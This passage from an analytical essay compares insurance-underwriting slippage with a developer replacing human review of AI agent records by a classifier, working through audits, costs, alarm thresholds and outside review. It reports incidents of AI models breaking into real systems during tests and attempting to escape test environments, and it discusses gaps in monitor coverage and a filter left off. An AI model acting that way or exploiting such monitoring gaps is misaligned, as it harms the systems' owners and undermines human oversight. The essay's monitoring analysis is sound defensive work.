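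The little evidence that exists is mostly unfavourable. Morant reports poor mortality in the earliest programmes, and Nagel mentions insurers seeing more early claims than they expected, but gives no figures.

A better test may come from a study of individual life insurance deaths from 2018 to 2024. Wurzburger and colleagues list it among the Society of Actuaries and LIMRA releases planned for 2026. The Society of Actuaries told insurers it would analyse the data by type of underwriting. If the study separates accelerated policies from the rest, it could provide the first industry-wide comparison of slippage estimates with actual deaths.

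### Deaths among people insurers would decline

One part of the slippage estimate has been tested against actual deaths: the assumption that applicants whom an insurer should have declined die at about five times the standard rate. For decades this figure was little more than convention.

Nagel tested it on records from the consulting firm Milliman, which had matched life insurance applicants to deaths. He used data on 16.7 million people who applied between the ages of 20 and 60, of whom about 256,000 died during the study. The records didn't include the insurers' decisions, so Nagel picked out the people an insurer would probably have declined, using both a Milliman risk score based on prescriptions, medical claims and credit data, and the severity of the drugs each person took. Of the 2.19 million people he picked out, about 120,000 died.

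Their mortality was about 16 times the standard in the first year after application, but four to five times by the tenth. The average over a policy's life therefore depends on how long the policy lasts. The last two columns below apply Nagel's figures for 45-year-olds to a programme in which 2% of approved applicants should have been declined.

| Length of policy | Relative mortality, men | Relative mortality, women | Added slippage, men | Added slippage, women |
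|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 702% | 837% | 12 points | 15 points |
| 20 years | 521% | 585% | 8 points | 10 points |
| 30 years | 432% | 466% | 7 points | 7 points |

Women's figures are higher because their standard mortality is lower. Among the people Nagel classed as declinable, men still died at higher rates than women.

The conventional estimate of 500% is about right for long policies but much too low for short ones. PartnerRe's usual estimate of 550% is roughly the average of the men's and women's figures for a 20-year policy. In *Hidden Volatility*, PartnerRe assumed an average of 550%, shifted its data to match, and studied how far individuals depart from that average. People with the worst risk scores approached 40 times standard mortality.

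The early deaths also make an insurer's first claims a poor guide to lifetime slippage. With 2% missed declines at 16 times the standard mortality, deaths would be about 30% higher than under full underwriting in the first year, but only about 7% higher by the tenth. An insurer that assumed the first year was typical would greatly overestimate lifetime slippage. One that had planned for a steady 9% excess might conclude that its programme had failed when it was performing as well as expected.

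Nagel used his judgement to make several adjustments. He removed a third of first-year deaths and a sixth of second-year deaths to account for applicants who would admit a serious illness and for claims an insurer would successfully contest. He also scaled the results so that healthy applicants matched a standard industry table. He chose cautious values, and without the first adjustment his estimate would have been much higher.

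A larger problem is that many accelerated programmes use the same risk score to decide who qualifies, so they would already have caught many of the people Nagel studied. The people who get through have scores that look fine, and Nagel acknowledges that their mortality is uncertain from his data. This is like the developer estimating the harm from failures its classifier missed by studying the failures it caught.

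PartnerRe's *Surprise Findings* examines the missed cases more directly because it starts from the test results that accelerated programmes do without. The laboratory company ExamOne supplied measurements for up to 500,000 life insurance applicants a year, matched to death records through 2018. A typical file covered 9 million people and about 72,000 deaths. PartnerRe chose six measurements and looked at people whose result on one of them was bad enough on its own for an insurer to decline them.

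Their mortality ranged from below 550% of the standard to above it. For people with very high levels of a liver enzyme called GGT, relative mortality was highest soon after they applied, then fell steeply but stayed well above the standard. Extreme obesity, a body mass index of 50 or more, raised mortality more steadily over time. PartnerRe considers these results strong support for its earlier work. They make 550% plausible as the average for missed declines but don't establish it, because that average depends on how many people with each condition are missed.

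The data have other limits. PartnerRe couldn't link one measurement to another, so it couldn't tell how much of the risk came from other illnesses. The comparison group for each measurement included people who were unhealthy in other ways, which probably makes the estimates too low. The government's list of deaths has become less complete, though missing deaths don't distort a ratio if they are equally common in both groups. PartnerRe found no serious bias by age, sex or smoking, but it published detailed results for only two of the six measurements.

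Both studies test how deadly a missed decline is, and neither shows how many there are. That number still comes from audits.

### Policies sold with and without an exam

Insurers waived medical exams long before accelerated underwriting, mainly for younger people and smaller policies. For decades the Society of Actuaries compared deaths among customers who had taken an exam with deaths among those who had only answered questions. These comparisons are the closest thing to a long-run test of what happens when insurers drop a costly check.

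The results offer only weak support for higher mortality without an exam. The Society of Actuaries' *Mortality Under Standard Ordinary Insurance Issues Between 1984 and 1985 Anniversaries* compares actual deaths in the early years of policies with the number a standard table predicts. The ratio was 90.5% for examined customers and 92.5% for unexamined ones, which implies about 2% more deaths without an exam. In the previous year's study, however, the ratio was 93.6% for examined customers and about 90% for unexamined ones. The exam's effect is unlikely to have reversed in one year. Different companies contributed to the two studies, and this difference could easily have reversed the result.

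Differences by age are somewhat more informative. The Society of Actuaries found that between 1977 and 1982, unexamined customers who had bought their policies at ages 30 to 44 died at significantly higher rates than examined customers did in the early years of their policies. Exams should matter more in middle age than in youth, because more people have health problems an exam could find.

The Society of Actuaries reported that in 1985–86, unexamined customers also had higher mortality at nearly all ages in the later years of their policies. But exam results become less informative over time, so a gap that persists after 15 years probably has more to do with who bought the policies than with the exam.

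The checks also changed over time. Insurers ordered far fewer exams after 1980, then somewhat more from 1987, an increase the Society of Actuaries links to the spread of blood testing. They didn't use automated prescription searches or predictive models to screen the unexamined customers of the 1980s. Those customers' death rates therefore can't confirm or refute a slippage estimate of 10% or 15% for a modern programme.

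### Reinsurers' interests

Most of the detailed slippage estimates come from reinsurers. They see audits from many insurers, which puts them in a good position to estimate slippage, but they also sell related services. PartnerRe markets monitoring and pricing tools called PRe EMPT. Munich Re's follow-up recommends electronic health records as a remedy for slippage and suggests they might return mortality to the fully underwritten level. Munich Re owned a company that supplied those records. Milliman, which employed Klein and Li and provided Nagel's data, sells the risk score that Nagel used.

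These firms benefit if insurers believe that slippage is serious and that better data or closer monitoring can reduce it. A reinsurer also loses money if it underestimates slippage. In Klein and Li's survey, insurers that reinsured their accelerated programmes passed on 60% to 65% of new cover on average. Reinsurers therefore have two reasons to prefer a high estimate. An insurer negotiating the price of reinsurance has reason to prefer a low one, and it supplies the audit results.

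None of this shows that the estimates are wrong. RGA's researchers recommended 27% instead of 38% as the saving from health records, which made the records look less valuable. But outsiders can't easily check the figures. Munich Re calculated its 12% and 15% from clients' confidential audits using its internal mortality assumptions, and its articles don't include the numbers another actuary would need to repeat the calculation.

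## Deciding on the switch and monitoring it afterwards

Replacing full reading with the classifier saves the developer $4.9 million a month but, by the audit's estimate, lets through 980 failures that specialists would have stopped. That is a saving of $5,000 per missed failure, so the switch is worthwhile only if the average missed failure costs less than that.

The threshold is uncertain because the count of missed failures is uncertain. The developer saves about $13,600 per missed failure if there are 360, the bottom of the audit's range, and about $2,300 if there are 2,130, the top. Anywhere in this range, the switch saves money overall if the average failure costs less than $2,300 and loses money if it costs more than $13,600. For costs between those two figures, the audit isn't precise enough to show whether the switch saves money.

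Under the repair costs assumed earlier ($20 for an incomplete log, $2,000 for a deletion of a customer's files), the six failures in the audit average $350, far below the threshold. If a deletion cost $20,000, the average would be $3,350, inside the uncertain zone. Both averages depend on a single deletion, and the range for deletions alone extends to 910 a month. That many would cost $1.8 million at $2,000 each, and the switch would still save money. If each cost $20,000, the total would be $18.2 million.

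In the first case, the developer can decide now, and spending $90,000 to read another 18,000 records would be a waste. In the second case, reading them could prevent a mistake that costs millions a month.

### Percentage slippage and dollar slippage

In their July 2026 article for RGA, Hu and Kocisak argue that the right measure of slippage depends on why the insurer waives the exam. If it only wants to spend less on policies it would have sold anyway, it should measure slippage in dollars. In their example, putting a 35-year-old man in the wrong risk class adds $69 to expected claims. At the prices Innes and Dalton assume, the fast route saves $89 per applicant. If the insurer made the $69 error on one applicant in ten, it would lose an average of $6.90 per applicant, far less than it saves.

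The same error on a $1 million policy would add $276. An insurer whose errors fall mostly on large policies or older customers can therefore lose money even when its percentage slippage looks acceptable.

If the insurer waives the exam to sell more policies, Hu and Kocisak prefer the percentage. They treat slippage as a kind of promotional cost that the insurer accepts in return for more business. Larger policies lose more dollars to slippage, but they also bring in more premium, so a percentage is easier to set against growth.

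In an invented example, an insurer earns $200 on a policy after $1,000 of expected claims. Slippage of 10% cuts the profit to $100, so the insurer has to sell twice as many policies to earn the same amount. At 25%, it loses $50 on every policy, and selling more increases the loss. Hu and Kocisak argue that extra sales can offset slippage, but only if the business stays profitable.

A developer may replace human review to stop paying people to read work its agents already do, or to let its agents do far more work than people could ever read. It can express slippage as harm per job rather than as a percentage, which would depend on how many failures the specialists used to miss. Slippage of $343,000 a month is about $0.35 for each of the 980,000 passed records.

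The two motives can lead to opposite decisions. If deletions cost $20,000, slippage is about $3.35 per record. That is less than the $5 cost of reading a record, so using the classifier is better than reading every record. But if each job earns the developer only $2, the developer loses money on every extra job. For work that would not exist without the cheap check, the right comparison is with not doing the work at all.

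### The coverage that really existed

Few organisations ever had specialists who read everything, the baseline for comparison so far. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, 11% of code changes had no human review even before the push to double output.

Suppose a second developer has the same agents and classifier, but its specialists read only a random tenth of the records, for $500,000 a month. They would catch 298 of the 2,980 failures and miss 2,682. With the classifier, the developer would miss 980 and pay $100,000, so slippage is negative and the switch also saves money.

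The result changes if the specialists had been reading the riskiest tenth and it contained 80% of the failures. They would then have missed only 596, so the switch would add 384 missed failures and save $400,000, or about $1,040 for each additional one, a much lower threshold than $5,000. A developer would get the wrong answer by assuming its old review was either complete or random.

Some automated checks cover more material than any team could read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases where its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. A first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access. Anthropic found that set while gathering material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned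 about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Having people read all 481 million would have cost $2.4 billion at $5 per transcript.

The wider scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe. It improved coverage, but its result is weak evidence about the miss rate, because finding four out of four is compatible with missing up to 53% of such incidents, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like.

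Coverage can also be smaller than the developer believes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons did not run on the contractor chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Even a classifier that tests well misses everything when it isn't running. The simplest precaution is to count the classifier's verdicts each day and compare the total with the number of records the agents produced.

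### Harms too large or permanent to average

A break-even rule treats one harm of $5 million as equal to a thousand harms of $5,000. That is reasonable if the developer can pay for the damage and carry on, but not if the harm would bankrupt the developer and leave the victims to bear the remaining losses, or if money can't undo it, as with a death.

An audit can't supply the necessary numbers anyway. Suppose an agent could cause a disaster costing $10 billion. The expected monthly harm would stay below the monthly saving of $4.9 million only if the chance of a disaster were below one in 2 billion per passed record. To show that by the rule of three, specialists would have to read about 6 billion records and find nothing. The developer would need 500 years to produce that many records.

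If the developer gives the disaster an enormous severity weight and includes it in the sum with everything else, the decision depends entirely on a guessed probability. At one in 20 billion, the expected harm is $490,000 a month, and at one in 200 million it is $49 million. Nobody can tell from the records which of these probabilities is correct.

It seems better to separate jobs by whether the damage could be repaired. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes separate arguments for reversible and irreversible threats from the company's internal use of its models. Reading records afterwards is good enough when people can reverse the damage, but when they can't, the check has to come before the action. After the break-ins, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person (Anthropic, *Improving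 our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

In the running example, 50,000 of the passed records came from jobs in which the agent could delete data or move money. The developer could have specialists approve the actions in all of these jobs before they take effect, for $250,000 a month, and still save $4.65 million. Human approval is no guarantee, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 14% of planted dangerous commands. Keeping backups that the agent can't touch may protect the developer more, because a deletion that staff can reverse is an ordinary cost that the break-even rule can handle.

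### Setting an alarm

After the switch, the developer needs to notice if the classifier gets worse. If 0.1% of passed records are failures, a monthly audit of 6,000 passed records finds six failures on average, but chance alone will often produce four or nine. A developer that investigates whenever the count reaches 11 will do so in about 4% of months if the failure rate hasn't changed, and in about 65% if it has doubled.

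| Records read each month | Alarm sounds at | False alarm | Catches a 50% rise | Catches a doubling | Catches a tripling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 9 failures | 15% | 54% | 84% | 99% |
| 6,000 | 11 failures | 4% | 29% | 65% | 97% |
| 6,000 | 13 failures | 1% | 12% | 42% | 91% |
| 24,000 | 33 failures | 5% | 71% | 99% | over 99% |

Moving the alarm threshold reduces either false alarms or missed doublings but increases the other. Reading more records reduces both, but the larger audit costs $120,000 a month instead of $30,000. The smaller audit may be enough if a doubling lasts, because an alarm set at 11 would catch it within three months 96% of the time, but each month of delay would let through another 980 failures.

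With a false alarm rate of 4% a month, the developer has a 41% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. To avoid overreacting, the developer could respond to an alarm by reading 12,000 fresh records for $60,000 and treating the rise as real only if they contain 18 or more failures. If the failure rate has doubled, this second audit will confirm the rise about 91% of the time. If nothing has changed, the two steps together will wrongly confirm a rise about once in 30 years.

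These figures assume that the developer knows the normal failure rate, but six failures in one audit are too few to establish it. If the true rate had been 0.15% all along, the alarm at 11 would sound in 29% of months even though nothing had changed. Several months of audits give a much better baseline than one. A developer that checks the count daily and wants to react as soon as it looks bad needs anytime-valid methods, such as those of Gao and colleagues.

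Serious failures are too rare for this kind of alarm. If audits normally find one deletion on average, an alarm set to go off at four deletions would give a false alarm in 2% of audits and detect a doubling of the rate in only 14%. The developer therefore has little choice but to investigate every deletion it finds.

### Splitting the results by period

Pooling all the audits since the switch can hide a bad year, although the larger sample gives a narrower range. Holt and Shubert show this with invented data for four years of insurance audits. They made the fourth year much worse than the others, but the total since launch rose only slightly because it included the three good years.

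Suppose the developer finds six failures in each of nine monthly audits, and then 12 in each of the next three.

| Audits | Failures found | Records read | Estimated missed failures a month | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First nine months | 54 | 54,000 | 980 | 740 to 1,280 |
| Last three months | 36 | 18,000 | 1,960 | 1,370 to 2,710 |
| All twelve | 90 | 72,000 | 1,225 | 985 to 1,510 |

The number of missed failures has doubled, but the pooled estimate has risen by only a quarter. The pooled range is narrower than the range for the last three months but doesn't contain the current estimate.

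Holt and Shubert advise insurers to start a new period whenever they introduce a new model, change the rules significantly or begin selling through a new partner, accepting a smaller sample to get a more relevant one. The developer should likewise restart the count when it introduces a new agent model or classifier version, changes the flagging threshold or takes on a large new customer. If models are becoming harder to monitor, as AISI finds, the results from an older model may well be too favourable.

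Restarting the estimate after each change leaves less data to base it on. A developer that changes its model every two months and reads 6,000 records a month will find only about 12 failures per model, so its estimate could be too high or too low by nearly half. To reduce this error, it could read 24,000 records in the first month after each change, when it knows least. If only the classifier changes, it can also run the new version on failures that earlier audits found, which costs almost nothing.

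Splitting audit results into too many groups can produce false alarms. Hu and Kocisak recommend breaking slippage down by nine factors, including age, policy size, sales channel and source of evidence, which helps an insurer find where the losses are. But if the developer divided its audits into 20 groups, each with a 4% chance of a false alarm, at least one group would look bad by chance more than half the time. Even in Holt and Shubert's example, the fourth year could have been an unlucky sample. A suspicious group is a reason to read more records from that group before changing anything.

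### When to bring the specialists back

The switch can still save money overall after a confirmed alarm. If missed failures double to 1,960 a month, the break-even harm falls to $2,500 per failure, but an average failure may still cost only $350. At $350 each, missed failures would have to reach 14,000 a month before full reading was worth its cost.

The developer can apply the same test to a single kind of job. Reading a record costs $5, so it pays if the chance of a failure multiplied by the cost of a failure exceeds $5. If a failure costs $350, reading pays for any group in which more than 1.4% of passed records are failures. The 20,000 records with warning signs in the earlier example are well above that threshold, since 5% of them were failures.

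The developer may no longer be able to read every record in any case. If a record takes five minutes to read, 1,000,000 records a month would occupy about 520 full-time specialists. The 26,000 records it reads after the switch need about 14. The developer couldn't hire and train the other 500 in a week, so in an emergency it would have to pause some of its agents until the specialists caught up.

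Anthropic has done something similar with its training environments, the tasks on which its models practise. By spring 2026, it was producing these faster than its systems could vet them. In April it froze changes for about a month, rebuilt its review process and required every repaired environment to pass review again before returning to training. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. After the summer's incidents, it paused the riskier environments for several weeks, and at the end of August some were still waiting for manual review.

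Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Bringing back human review therefore helps only if the reviewers have time to do it properly.

The developer should write down its conditions before the switch, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away a bad result.

| What happens | Response | When the response ends |
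|---|---|---|
| A second audit confirms an alarm | Specialists read all records from the affected kinds of job | Engineers have fixed the cause, and two monthly audits stay below the alarm |
| An agent does damage that nobody can reverse | Pause every job with the same permissions | A block on that action has stopped planted attempts |
| Some records have no classifier verdict | Hold or read those records | The two daily counts match again |
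| A new model, classifier or rule takes effect | Read 24,000 records in the first month | The larger audit raises no alarm |
| Specialists read less than 90% of the planned audit | Allow no new kinds of job | They have read the missing records |

The thresholds here are only illustrations, and a developer with costlier failures would want stricter ones.

### What an outsider needs to see

A developer that saves $4.9 million a month has an interest in a low estimate of slippage, so customers and regulators may want someone else to check the estimate. For example, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low, and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

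Their best guess was that the rating was right, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Similarly, an insurer whose small audit finds no missed declines cannot be confident that the audit would have detected them.

The internal version of the report included examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader who sees only a miss rate can't tell whether the missed cases were subtle or glaring.

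Jurkovic and colleagues worked from the report alone and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. METR later had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which instead examines how far AI is speeding up the company's research. That time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it was and wasn't free to discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing but have to rely on METR's account of what it showed.

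Conclusions can also change during a review. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, it published its original review and an updated one that allowed for changes it expected Anthropic to make, and explained how the two differed.

To judge the invented developer's estimate of 980 missed failures, an outsider would need at least:

- the number of records on every route, including any that the classifier never checked;
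- the method of choosing the 6,000 records, and the number that specialists couldn't open or didn't read;
- the counts for each month, with the versions of the model and classifier;
- the definition of a failure and the severity weights, with the dates on which the developer set them;
- the share of planted failures that the specialists caught;
- the audited records themselves.

The last item is the most sensitive because task records may contain customers' data, but without it the outsider can't tell whether the specialists judged the records correctly. Rereading a few hundred records wouldn't be enough to check a failure rate of 0.1%. Rereading all 6,000 would cost $30,000, or 0.6% of what the developer saves in a month.

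An outsider should also ask why the estimated harm is low. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic mainly because its models had limited abilities, and much less because of its safeguards or training. If slippage is low only because the developer's agents can't yet do much damage, more capable agents could raise it sharply even if the classifier missed no more failures than before.
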